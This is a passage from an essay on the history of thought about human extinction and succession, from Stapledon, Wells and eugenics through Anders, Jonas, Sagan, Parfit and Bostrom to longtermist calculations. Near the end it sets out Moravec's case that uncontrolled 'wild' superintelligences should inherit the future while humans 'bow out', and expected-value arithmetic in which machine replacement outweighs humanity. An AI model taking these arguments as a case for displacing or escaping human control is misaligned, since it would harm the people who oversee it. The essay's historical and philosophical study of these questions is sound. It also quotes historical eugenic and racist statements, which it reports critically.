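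He claimed to be predicting what would happen, whatever anyone wanted, and admitted that imagining these changes repelled him. He named Aldous Huxley, D. H. Lawrence and Bertrand Russell as writers who had turned against mechanisation or feared where it was going, and conceded that his opponents might be as right as he was. But he seems to have favoured change. He called daring and experiment "the essential quality of life", and predicted that every age would have "very sane reactionaries" who warned people to stay as they were.

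*Last and First Men* (1930), a novel by the philosopher Olaf Stapledon, is a history of the next two billion years in which eighteen species, beginning with ours, follow one another. Stapledon wrote in the preface that he wanted "to mould our hearts to entertain new values", not to prophesy. He calls all eighteen species "men", including one that flies and one that consists of enormous brains.

The giant brains in Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* are the nearest thing in the book to pure intelligence. The Third Men build them, and the brains enslave their makers and then almost exterminate them. They come to understand the physical world extremely well, but eventually realise that they cannot grasp questions of value, because they have almost none of the bodily feelings through which things come to matter. So they design a Fifth species with strong bodies and emotions as well as powerful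 minds, and it supplants them. If Stapledon had thought that intelligence was what deserved to survive, he could have ended the history with the brains.

In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men*, the Moon threatens the Earth, so the Fifth Men move to Venus and kill the intelligent creatures in its oceans. They argue that the creatures are less developed than humans and doomed anyway, but the slaughter leaves them alternating between despair and elation. At the end of the novel, when the Sun is about to destroy the Eighteenth Men on Neptune, the last of them try to scatter the seeds of new life among the stars, though they don't expect to succeed. One says that it is "very good to have been man" and compares humanity to a piece of music that is ending. People value a piece of music for itself, and no other piece, however good, can make up for losing it.

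Stapledon took a wider view in *Star Maker* (1937), where the human species is a minor episode. The narrator visits many kinds of intelligent being, some of them joined telepathically into minds that span whole worlds, and finds that even the stars are conscious. For Stapledon, the awakening of spirit matters wherever in the cosmos it happens and whatever kind of being it happens in. The book is the clearest expression of that view among major works of the period, though he valued community and insight more than problem-solving.

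### Trustees of evolution

The zoologist Julian Huxley, a grandson of Thomas, drew a more flattering view of humanity from the same biology. In *If I Were Dictator* (1934) he wrote that other organisms are passive subjects of evolutionary forces, whereas man "can become the conscious trustee of Evolution". Without guidance, evolution might go backwards or get stuck. A trustee looks after something on behalf of others, and the trust can pass to someone else who is fit to hold it. On this view, humans are important because only they can do the job, and their extinction would be an immense loss for as long as that remained true.

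A trustee of evolution also has to decide which changes to encourage, and nearly all these writers supported eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by influencing who has children. Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, launched the movement with a book in 1883. The US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation in 1927, and Germany introduced it in 1933. Harper, who uses this history to criticise today's research on extinction risks, shows that British eugenicists often presented their cause as a rescue. The physician Caleb Saleeby announced in 1909 that "eugenics is going to save the world". Leonard Darwin, a son of Charles, warned in 1925 that civilisation would collapse unless the "unfit" had fewer children. In 1928 Charles Bond compared poor people he considered biologically feeble to "parasitic cancer cells".

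Wells supported eugenics most strongly in *Anticipations of the Reaction of Mechanical and Scientific Progress upon Human Life* (1901), where he wrote that those among the "black, and brown, and dirty-white, and yellow people" who did not meet the new needs of efficiency would have to go. In his 1902 lecture he looked forward, more mildly, to a deliberate improvement of "the blood and character of the race". By *A Modern Utopia* (1905) he was attacking race prejudice, but he still supported selection. In *The Science of Life* (around 1930), Wells, his son G. P. Wells and Julian Huxley were pleased that pleasure-seekers were using birth control, because they would leave the future to people who cared about posterity.

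Harper quotes a sentence from Haldane's *Daedalus* (1923) according to which civilisation would have collapsed, because of the "greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population", if scientists had not learned to grow babies outside the womb. Haldane gives that sentence to "a rather stupid undergraduate" writing 150 years in the future, so it is not a straightforward statement of policy. Elsewhere in the book he describes the eugenic official as a mixture of policeman, priest and procurer. This doesn't show that he rejected the idea, since he plainly took the control of human reproduction seriously.

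In a 1931 radio talk, "The Remaking of Man", Stapledon discussed a eugenic future and warned that some accident might "disinfect the earth of the microbe, man". Huxley told the Eugenics Society in 1936 that, without eugenics, "humanity will gradually destroy itself". Bernal expected less from eugenics. He thought it might eventually make people healthy, beautiful and long-lived, but that they would still be human.

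Huxley was also among the best-known opponents of racial eugenics. With the anthropologist A. C. Haddon he attacked Nazi race theory in *We Europeans* (1935), and Harper acknowledges that Huxley spoke out strongly against the Nazi programme. Haldane, a firm anti-imperialist, criticised both racial doctrines and compulsory sterilisation in *Heredity and Politics* (1938). In 1939 the two men signed a statement by geneticists that no people has a monopoly of good genes, and that nobody could fairly compare the genetic worth of individuals while their living conditions were so unequal. Both men still wanted future generations to be genetically better than the present one.

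People could support eugenics without thinking intelligence was valuable no matter who or what had it. Many eugenicists were anxious about one nation, class or race, which is nearly the opposite view. But like those who saw humanity as a stage in a longer development, they regarded living people partly as material for something better.

### Writers who still mourned humanity

The older attachments did not disappear. When Wells attacked the worship of humanity in 1902, Comte's English follower Frederic Harrison was still defending it, eloquently by Wells's own account. Even plans to settle space could come from concern for particular human beings. According to Moynihan, the Russian Nikolai Fedorov was one of two writers who realised in the 1890s that humanity could survive in the long run only by leaving the Earth. Fedorov also believed that the common task of the living was to use science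 to bring back everyone who had ever died, and the resurrected would need somewhere to live.

J.-H. Rosny aîné came close to the replacement case in *The Death of the Earth* (1910). The Finch and Pea's *Apocalypse 1910* (2014) describes the novel as a secular version of the old story of the last man. Nearly all the planet's water has gone, and a few communities survive in desert oases while a new, iron-based form of life spreads around them. The last man, Targ, thinks back over the history of life before he lies down and lets these creatures take his blood. The ending is an elegy even though life will continue. The iron creatures are so strange that readers can't tell whether anything like a human mind will continue too.

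Karel Čapek removed that uncertainty in *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that introduced the word "robot". His robots are artificial people, made from a synthetic substance, who work and reason better than their makers and kill all of them but one. The survivor, Alquist, despairs even though he is surrounded by intelligent beings. He accepts robots as humanity's successors only when two of them fall in love and each offers to die for the other, and he sends the pair out as a new Adam and Eve. Their intelligence alone had not persuaded him.

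Some opponents of the machine could also accept human extinction. Bernal counted D. H. Lawrence among the machine's opponents, yet in *Women in Love* (1920) Lawrence's hero Birkin consoles himself with the thought that the creative mystery behind nature could replace man with a finer being, as the horse replaced the mastodon. Birkin is thinking of life in general and has no special regard for intellect.

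C. S. Lewis wrote *Out of the Silent Planet* (1938) partly in answer to Stapledon and to Haldane's essay. In the novel, a physicist named Weston tells the ruler of Mars that mankind must spread from world to world, whatever forms its descendants take and whoever is in the way. The ruler replies that Weston can't love the human body or mind, since he would let both change beyond recognition, and concludes that he loves only "the very seed itself". Lewis thought descent alone was a poor thing to care about. Someone who valued intelligence in any carrier could agree with Lewis, and would add that Weston should have respected the Martians more, since they are intelligent too.

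### How far had opinion moved by 1939?

By 1939 there were several well-known books in which the end of *Homo sapiens* was no great loss, provided that something better came after. This view was largely new. Believers in the principle of plenitude had also been calm about the end of humanity, but they expected the same sort of creature to reappear, here or elsewhere. Wells and Bernal expected humanity's successors to be superior, and thought that people then alive could help to bring them about.

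But these writers did not work independently. Huxley wrote a textbook with Wells, Haldane and Bernal were both Cambridge scientists on the political left, and Stapledon's falling Moon and flight to Venus closely follow Haldane's. Their work shows what one British circle was thinking, and perhaps what its many readers enjoyed, but not what Europeans in general believed. Several of the most striking passages also come from invented speakers with whom the writers at least partly disagreed.

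Only some of these writers came to value "intelligent life". Bernal did, and so, in a broader sense, did Stapledon in *Star Maker*. Wells and Haldane wrote about humanity's descendants, and when either of them imagined intelligent beings with a different ancestry, he treated them as rivals. Most of the group had come to care about preserving the human lineage rather than the human form.

Haldane and Bernal broke more clearly with Kant, who held that each person is an end and has a worth that nothing can replace. Haldane called the value of the individual negligible compared with the destiny of the race, and Bernal discussed thinning out unimproved humans in a single calm sentence. Neither had to prefer intelligence to humanity to write this, since a devoted nationalist or someone who worshipped the human species might have written the same.

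Almost nobody had proposed that machines with no human ancestry should inherit the Earth. Butler's machines need human servants, and Bernal's mechanical beings start out as people. Čapek let manufactured creatures take over, but only after they had learned to love. Before thinking machines could replace the human descendants Wells imagined as heirs, someone had to argue that a thing people build can be their offspring. The roboticist Hans Moravec did so half a century later.

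## What did the atomic bomb change?

The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 made few people afraid of human extinction. As Torres recounts in Salon, most people saw atomic bombs as more powerful weapons that states might use to destroy civilisation, but not the species. People began to fear extinction after the hydrogen bomb was developed, and especially after Castle Bravo, an American test in the Marshall Islands in 1954. The explosion was two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, and its fallout reached North America, India, Europe and Australia. A war fought with hundreds of such bombs might therefore poison the whole planet.

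Wells, Haldane and Stapledon had imagined humanity taking millions of years to produce successors. A nuclear war might happen within their readers' lifetimes and would leave no successors. People who valued human beings and people who valued intelligence had equally good reason to fear the bomb, so fearing it didn't show which of the two someone valued. Over the next forty years, writers found new arguments for both views.

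### An appeal to the species

On 23 December 1954, in a broadcast called "Man's Peril", Bertrand Russell warned a radio audience of about eight million that a war with hydrogen bombs might end in universal death. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* traces the most famous anti-nuclear statement of the period to this broadcast. Albert Einstein signed the statement in the last days of his life, and nine other scientists also signed it.

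*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) asked readers to think of themselves only as members of a biological species "whose disappearance none of us can desire". The passage doesn't mention reason or dignity. Taken literally, it expresses attachment to the human species more plainly than anything in Kant.

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto also had a tactical reason for referring to the human species. It promised not to use a single word that would appeal to one side of the Cold War more than the other, and communists and anti-communists all belonged to the species. It also appealed to readers' personal concerns, saying that "mankind" felt vague and abstract and that the danger was to themselves, their children and their grandchildren. An equivalence theorist could accept that reason. The manifesto promised "continual progress in happiness, knowledge, and wisdom" if people gave up war, and beings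 other than humans could have all of these.

Russell and Einstein treated extinction as worse than the deaths it would involve. They called the destruction of great cities one of the "minor disasters" of a nuclear war, because the world might recover within a few centuries from the loss of London, New York and Moscow.

In the broadcast, Russell had given a reason for caring about the species that he left out of the manifesto. He said some people had shown, in art, literature and religion, a sublimity of feeling "which makes the species worth preserving". So he valued the species at least partly for what its best members had felt and created. Another signatory, the geneticist Hermann Muller, evidently saw no conflict between saving the species and changing it. He had drafted the 1939 statement on human genetics that Huxley and Haldane signed, and in the 1960s he was still proposing sperm banks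 to improve the human stock.

### What the living owe to the dead and the unborn

The German philosopher Günther Anders made an argument that depended much more on human history. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), he proposed replacing the sentence "All men are mortal" with the claim that humanity as a whole can be killed. He thought that a nuclear war would kill the dead as well as the living. The dead still belong to a world in which others remember them, speak their languages and use what they built. If nobody were left, it would be as though they had never lived.

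Anders later put the idea into a parable. Noah, tired of warning people who won't listen, puts on mourning clothes and goes into the street. When bystanders ask who has died, he tells them that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. He is mourning them today because no one will be left to do it after the flood. That evening a carpenter offers to help him build the ark, so that the prophecy will turn out false.

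The second death can't be a change in the past, since it will always be true that the people of ancient Rome lived. Most of them are already forgotten. Anders is more convincing if his point is that people begin things that only later generations can continue, and extinction would leave no one to do so. Comte's religion of humanity had implied something similar, but Anders drew the conclusion about extinction.

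If machines replaced humans, they could keep the archives, read Latin and perhaps even grieve. Humans aren't necessary if the dead need only someone to remember them. Anders would probably not have been satisfied with this. In the same book he described "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel, when they compare themselves with their own flawless machines, at having been born instead of manufactured. He saw this shame as a sickness of the age, and a person who had it would readily hand over the archives to machines.

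Hans Jonas, who like Anders had studied under Heidegger, argued that people have a duty to ensure humanity continues. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) he told people to act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He thought a person may risk her own life but not the existence of humanity. He was as concerned about slow environmental damage and genetic engineering as about bombs. He noticed that Kant's test, whether one could will that everybody follow the same principle, doesn't rule out extinction, because the idea of humanity ending contains no contradiction. He therefore thought the duty needed its own basis.

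Jonas found this basis in the human ability to take responsibility. A newborn baby can't survive unless someone looks after it, and he thought that anyone who sees it breathing can see that they ought to look after it. As far as we know, only humans can recognise such a duty and answer for what they do. If they disappeared, there would be no responsibility anywhere, so their first responsibility is to make sure that there are still responsible beings. Jonas said that this duty is owed to the idea of humanity, not to particular future people, who might never exist and so might never have a complaint.

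People who can act responsibly should do so, but, as Clifton objected in the case of rationality, it doesn't obviously follow that they must produce more people with the same ability. Jonas replied that a world with responsibility is better than one without it, though he conceded that this was a metaphysical claim he couldn't strictly prove.

His argument also seems to support a wider conclusion than he drew, because if responsibility is what matters, a machine able to take responsibility should count. Jonas doubted that any machine could. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) he argued that a torpedo that steers itself towards a target carries out a purpose but doesn't have one, because nothing is at stake for it. A living thing has to keep taking in food and air or it will die, so things can matter to it. On that view, the successors in the replacement case would be no more responsible than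 the torpedo. If he was wrong, his basis for the duty is carrier-neutral, even though the duty mentions only humans.

The American journalist Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, brought concern for the unborn to a much larger audience. He wrote that nuclear weapons grew out of history and "threaten to end history". He called the middle part of his book "The Second Death", meaning the death of the species as distinct from the deaths of the people now alive. To separate the two, he compared two catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive and may eventually repopulate the Earth. In the other, a chemical makes everyone sterile but does no other harm, so nobody dies early, but within about a century no people are left. Schell thought that people were so overwhelmed by the deaths in a nuclear war that they failed to notice the separate loss of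 all later generations.

Sidgwick described the loss as a quantity of happiness, but Schell held that human beings have a sacred worth *for human beings*, who are also the source of the standards by which they judge everything else. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what humanity is worth to the universe. Finneron-Burns later made a similar appeal to kinship. Neither would have to accept capable machines as a substitute, although the machines might well have a sacred worth for one another.

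Schell expected a nuclear war to destroy the ozone layer. That theory has not held up, according to a New York Review of Books review of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on extinction risks. But Schell's comparison of the two catastrophes doesn't depend on how likely either of them is.

### Intelligence under a silent sky

Physicists who had worked on the bomb also helped start the other line of thought. According to The Conversation, a group of them were walking to lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, laughing at a cartoon in which aliens steal New York's dustbins. Over the meal, Enrico Fermi asked, "Where, then, is everybody?" The galaxy is so large and old that other intelligent beings should have had time to make themselves noticed.

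Ten years later the astronomer Frank Drake pointed a radio telescope in West Virginia at two nearby stars and detected no alien signals. In 1961 he wrote an equation for the number of civilisations in the galaxy whose signals we might detect. He multiplied the number of stars that form each year by the share that have planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, and the shares of those planets on which life begins, intelligence evolves and a civilisation develops radio. He then multiplied the result by the average number of years such a civilisation lasts.

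Drake guessed that all the terms before the last multiplied to about one a year, so the number of civilisations would roughly equal their average lifetime in years. If they last ten thousand years, the galaxy has about ten thousand, scattered among more than a hundred billion stars. In 1961, the year of the Berlin crisis, nuclear war was an obvious reason their lifetime might be much shorter. If civilisations blow themselves up within a century of inventing radio, there are only about a hundred, and any two are likely to be too far apart to exchange messages before one is gone.

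Humanity appears in this equation only as one example of a civilisation with radio. If astronomers had picked up a signal, they would have found what they were looking for whether an animal or a machine had sent it. They got used to asking about intelligence in general, though they had no interest in devaluing human beings.

The silence soon seemed more significant. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart pointed out that there are no aliens here, even though a civilisation whose ships travelled at a tenth of the speed of light could spread across the galaxy in a few million years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age. The physicist Frank Tipler added in 1980 that aliens wouldn't have to come themselves, because they could send machines that build copies of themselves. Both men concluded that we are probably alone. Others replied that astronomers had listened to very little of the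 sky, and that aliens might have many reasons for staying at home.

According to The Conversation, people began to care about the human future when they first suspected, long before Fermi, that the universe was empty. In 1750, when most people still thought the universe was crowded, one British astronomer compared the loss of a planet to the daily births and deaths on Earth. But if there are no other thinking beings, and none will evolve to replace us, whatever is valuable about thinking depends on us.

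Rarity makes a loss worse only if the thing lost is already valuable, because then nothing else can make up for it. There may be only one pebble of a certain shape in the world, and no one would mourn it. So anyone who thinks humanity's extinction would be less bad if there were intelligent aliens must value something that humans and aliens have in common. The argument from the silent sky is therefore carrier-neutral. It gives humans enormous importance as the only known carriers of intelligence, but they would matter less if there were others, including any that humans had built.

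The astronomer Carl Sagan expected the galaxy to contain many civilisations and argued publicly against Tipler. But because so many accidents had gone into human evolution, he concluded in *Cosmos* (1980) that "There will be no humans elsewhere," which would make us irreplaceable even if intelligence is common.

### Sagan counts the unborn

In 1983 Sagan and four colleagues warned of a "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities would block out the Sun and ruin harvests around the world. Forty biologists who met to consider the findings said they couldn't rule out the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. Some people thought this made little difference to policy, because strategists already expected a nuclear war to kill several hundred million people, and killing everybody would be only about ten times worse.

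Sagan (1983) replied, in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, that this leaves out everybody who would never be born. He assumed that the population would stay the same, that people would live for about 100 years, and that humanity would last for ten million years, which he took to be typical of a successful species. Ten million years contain 100,000 lifetimes of 100 years. He gave no figure for the population, but his total implies five billion, slightly more than the number of people then alive:

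5,000,000,000 people × 100,000 lifetimes = 500,000,000,000,000 people

This is 500 trillion, so on this measure extinction is a million times worse than a war that killed 500 million, rather than ten times worse.

The total depends heavily on the assumptions. The review in The New York Review of Books gives a million years as the lifespan of a typical mammal species, which would reduce the figure to 50 trillion. If people lived for only 50 years, a quadrillion would fit into the same period, but the total time lived would be the same, and hardly anyone would consider that an improvement. Even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, people yet to be born still greatly outnumber the living.

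Sagan was counting human beings. He based the length of the future on the lifespan of a biological species, and wrote of our descendants "for as long as there will be humans". Later estimates that include digital minds are vastly larger. Sagan thought the loss went beyond his number. He offered it in case anyone insisted on measuring extinction numerically, and listed other measures, such as science and culture, the planet's long evolutionary past, and what our ancestors' lives had meant because of what they passed on. The last of these is close to the second death that Anders feared.

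Nuclear winter now seems less likely to kill everyone than it did in 1983. Ord concluded that it probably would not, and he put the risk that nuclear war will destroy humanity or its prospects over the next century at about one in a thousand. But with 500 trillion lives at stake, even a one-in-a-thousand risk means an expected loss of 500 billion lives. Critics distrust large estimates of the number of future lives because they turn any small risk into a huge expected loss.

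### Parfit's last one per cent

The British philosopher Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100 per cent. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, though he expected most people to say the opposite. Measured by deaths, the difference between peace and the first war is greater. With five billion people alive, the first war would kill 4.95 billion, and the second would kill 50 million more.

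His reason was the length of the future. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If this whole possible history took a day, everything so far would have taken less than a second. The survivors of the smaller war might still have the rest of that history ahead of them.

Parfit said that two very different groups would share his view. Classical utilitarians, such as Sidgwick, would regret the loss of happiness. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about what Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world. They would regret losing the greatest achievements, which are probably still to come. Parfit had particular hopes for ethics without religion, which few people had studied systematically before about 1960.

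The second group matters because the first has a well-known problem, which Parfit had described earlier in the book. If more happiness is always better, then some enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people who all live as well as the luckiest people do now. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion and admitted that he had not found a theory that avoided it and solved the other problems he had raised. Someone who refuses to add up happiness this way can still accept his verdict on the two wars.

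Both groups have to assume the future will be good. Parfit also held that suffering is always bad and that there is no limit to how bad it can be, so a miserable enough future would be worse than none.

In 1984 Parfit wrote about the destruction of "mankind" without discussing what might replace it. But the species isn't on his list of losses, and nothing on the list has to be human. If machines replaced us, the utilitarians would have nothing to regret as long as the machines were happy, nor would the second group as long as the machines did science, made art and treated one another justly.

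Parfit later came close to saying this himself. In *On What Matters*, Parfit (2017) hoped that "our descendants or successors" would spread through the galaxy, and that future humans "or supra-humans" would achieve goods we can't yet imagine. He added that survival matters even more if we are the only rational beings in the universe, which is the argument from the silent sky. In a paper on future people, Parfit (2017) rejected principles on which it wouldn't be worse if everyone chose to have no children and human history ended. His reason was what "our successors could achieve" over the next million or billion years.

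"Successors" might simply mean later generations, and Parfit didn't say whether he would have included machines. But he had no special attachment to the human animal. In his 2012 paper "We Are Not Human Beings", he had argued that each of us is the conscious, thinking part of a human organism, not the organism itself.

### Asking the public

Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's guess about how most people would answer his comparison in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They changed "peace" to "no catastrophe", did not specify a nuclear war, and lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99 to 80 per cent to make humanity's recovery more believable. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst were then asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and the middle outcome or the one between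 the middle outcome and extinction.

The main experiment randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, much as in Schell's example. In a third, the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, they told them that if humanity survived, it would eventually have a very long and happy future. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows the percentage who thought the step from 80 to 100 per cent was greater.

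| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| People die, with a reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| People die, with a happy future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

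Parfit was right about most people. Lowering the death toll to 80 per cent should even have favoured his view, because the last step now kills 20 per cent of the population instead of 1 per cent. The results exclude participants who ranked the outcomes differently, who made up 17 per cent of the British group that read the basic version and 34 per cent of the students. Anyone who thought extinction better than near-extinction would be among those excluded.

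Schubert and colleagues think that people concentrate on the victims and forget the future. The zebra version supports this, since people presumably feel less for each zebra. The evidence from sterilisation is weaker, because the American result did not clearly differ from the basic version's. An equivalence theorist could also object that the participants hadn't forgotten the future. After reading that extinction would leave humanity with no future at all, half of the British participants and most of the Americans still thought losing the first 80 per cent was the greater loss.

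The American and student experiments were replications by the same team, and no independent group seems to have repeated Parfit's comparison since. The closest later work is *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026). In three surveys, between 66 and 70 per cent of American and Chinese participants said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. In the 2019 study, 78 per cent of 183 Americans had said that extinction would be bad, but they were not offered the answer "neither good nor bad", which more than a fifth chose in each of the later surveys. The 2026 participants thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they considered extinction bad even without suffering. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future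 generations.

None of these studies included a successor to humanity. In the version with the happy future, Schubert and colleagues told participants that extinction would mean no more humans and the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture. The 77 per cent may have been thinking of the people, their happiness, or their knowledge and culture. Likewise, the participants who told Coleman and colleagues that they would regret the loss of human progress might or might not be content for machines to continue it. To find out, researchers could describe two worlds in which everyone becomes sterile, one where machines preserve human knowledge and culture and one where nothing does, and ask whether the first is any better.

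## How did "humanity" come to include machine descendants?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be humanity's offspring. He pointed out that humans depend not only on their genes but also on culture, a vast amount of information stored in their heads, in libraries and, increasingly, in computers. Culture still needed humans to maintain it, but he expected machines to learn to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA would no longer be needed.

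Wells and Haldane cared who humanity's heirs were, but they thought of heirs as biological descendants. Moravec traced descent through culture instead. By that standard, a robot that had learned everything it knew from people would be an heir, unlike Wells's Martians.

He also thought people should welcome these heirs. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of his later book *Robot*, he accepted that machines could soon displace humans from existence. This alarmed him less than many people because he saw the machines as "ourselves in more potent form" and as humanity's best hope of a long future. He therefore thought humans should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Before that, "tame" superintelligences might look after people in a comfortable retirement, but the future would belong to "wild" ones beyond human control.

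One weakness in the comparison with parents is that parents would die even if they didn't make way for their children, whereas a species has no fixed lifespan and might live alongside its machines. It is also unclear how long the wild intelligences would resemble us. In a passage from *Robot* quoted in the publisher's description on AbeBooks, Moravec says that machines which "share our goals and values" can be viewed as children of our minds. Machines that nobody can control might not keep those goals.

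The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* makes the related objection that humans probably have more in common with their distant lemur-like ancestor than machines would have with humans. That animal could not have imagined a good human life, and ours would terrify it. So people can't assume that a world which suits robots would be better than their own. A defender of Moravec could answer that hardly anyone now regrets what became of the animal's descendants, but we are those descendants, so we are not impartial judges.

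Moravec also thought that people might become machines themselves. He held that a person is a pattern: "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved." On this view, a copy of someone's mind in a computer would be the same person, whereas a child is somebody new. People still conflate the two ideas. In The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026), a guest at a Silicon Valley dinner recalled the host saying that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, since they could upload their consciousnesses instead.

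Moravec described the machines as children, but he did not call them human. In *Mind Children*, the human race has been "swept away by the tide of cultural change". He also did not attach lasting importance to the family line. According to *The New Atlantis*, he imagined a civilisation of minds spreading out from the Sun and merging with any alien civilisation it met, once they could translate each other's memories.

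### "Earth-originating intelligent life"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the change of meaning its most influential wording. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In the next sentence he described it as a risk to "humankind as a whole", as if intelligent life from Earth and humankind were the same thing. They more or less were at the time, because humans were the only candidates for such intelligent life.

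Bostrom mentioned potential because he wanted to separate disasters that humanity could recover from, such as a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade, from those it could not. His classification of disasters explains why he avoided naming the species. He was a transhumanist, someone who hopes people will use technology to overcome their biological limits, and he counted it as an existential disaster if humans survived but could never develop into "posthumanity". Defining the risk as the end of *Homo sapiens* would have excluded that outcome, and would have made a happy future in which everyone had become posthuman count as a catastrophe.

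Toby Ord gave the same reason more openly in *The Precipice* (2020), where he warned that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy" (quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*).

Bostrom's phrase makes him sound more attached to intelligence than he was. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he worried about a future with advanced technology and plenty of intelligence but nobody conscious to enjoy it. He compared this future to a Disneyland without children and thought it would be worthless.

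### A footnote about the word "human"

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) broadened the meaning of "human". They argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, so they need to estimate how many people the future might hold. In a footnote, they define "human" to include *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of "at least comparable moral status", even if they aren't biological. A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake.

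They include machine descendants because, they argue, conscious machines could well matter as much as people do. They also argue that the leading theories of mind allow a computer to be conscious, and that progress in computing makes this a realistic prospect. Leaving such machines out of the total would be like leaving out everyone born after a certain date.

This explains the condition about moral status better than the one about descent. Greaves and MacAskill measure value by adding up welfare, and an equally happy creature with no connection to Earth would add just as much. The most likely reason they mention descendants is practical, since people today can influence the future of their own civilisation but can do very little about any other.

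Including machines makes a large difference to the estimates in the table, which Greaves and MacAskill take from the researcher Toby Newberry. The smallest, 10¹⁴ (100 trillion), is not far from Sagan's 500 trillion.

| Where civilisation exists | Future lives without digital minds | Future lives with digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| The Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

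Digital minds raise the totals because they could live in many more environments, travel between stars more easily, and turn energy into conscious life more efficiently than biological bodies do.

### What replacement costs, in numbers

Suppose that a future in which humans carry on would contain 100 units of welfare, a future in which machines replace them would contain 120, and an empty world would contain none. As in the replacement case, nobody suffers while humanity dies out. Someone who cares only about welfare, whatever has it, works out the loss by subtracting the welfare of the world that follows from the welfare of the human future:

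Loss if nothing follows: 100 − 0 = 100

Loss if the machines follow: 100 − 120 = −20

A negative loss is a gain, so on this view the replacement makes things better by 20 units. If the machines' lives contained only 90 units, the replacement would make things worse by 10. If the machines felt nothing, it would be as bad as leaving the world empty.

Now suppose that the continued existence of humanity also has a value of its own, *V*, which is present only in the human future:

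Loss if the machines follow: (100 + *V*) − 120 = *V* − 20

If humanity's value for its own sake, *V*, is 10, replacing humanity with machines is a gain of 10, and if *V* is 30, it is a loss of 10. Replacement becomes a loss once *V* exceeds 20, the machines' advantage in welfare. So two people can agree that humanity is valuable for its own sake and still disagree about replacement, because one puts that value at 10 and the other at 30.

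### When the machines number 10⁵⁸

An advantage of 20 per cent is very small by the standards of this literature. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider the possibility that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, providing 120 months of life instead of one. They add that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than people and perhaps feel pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. The idea goes back to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that benefits so much more from everything than anyone else does that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone else to it.

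The best-known estimate of how many digital people there could be comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading guide to the book, the matter and energy that humanity might eventually reach could support at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations. That is enough for 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives, at about 10²⁷ operations each. An emulation is a working copy of a human brain in software. Bostrom assumed that no aliens had reached other galaxies first.

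Let each life, human or digital, be worth one unit. If humans stay on Earth and have 10¹⁴ lives ahead of them, while machines would go on to have 10⁵⁸, the calculation becomes:

Loss if the machines follow: (10¹⁴ + *V*) − 10⁵⁸

For this to be a loss, *V* would have to be about 10⁴⁴ times the value of all future human lives, assuming humans stay on Earth. Hardly anyone who values humanity for its own sake would set *V* that high. Even if humans settled the Milky Way and had 10³⁶ lives, *V* would have to be 10²² times the value of those lives.

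In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi called consciousness in AI "extraordinarily unlikely", at least in today's kind of digital, silicon-based hardware. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell agrees that current systems are not conscious, but in *Could AI become conscious?* (2026) he thinks that ruling it out in principle is a stretch. Even if the chance that machines would be conscious is only one in a trillion, the expected number of conscious lives is still 10⁴⁶. Doubt therefore defeats the argument only if one is certain that machines would not be conscious, or if one refuses to let tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide what to do. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their own case may depend on how one treats such probabilities.

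Another way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that value keeps growing in proportion to the number of lives. If no amount of welfare could be worth more than 150 units, the machine future would be worth at most 50 more than a human future worth 100, and a *V* of 60 would be enough to make the human future better.

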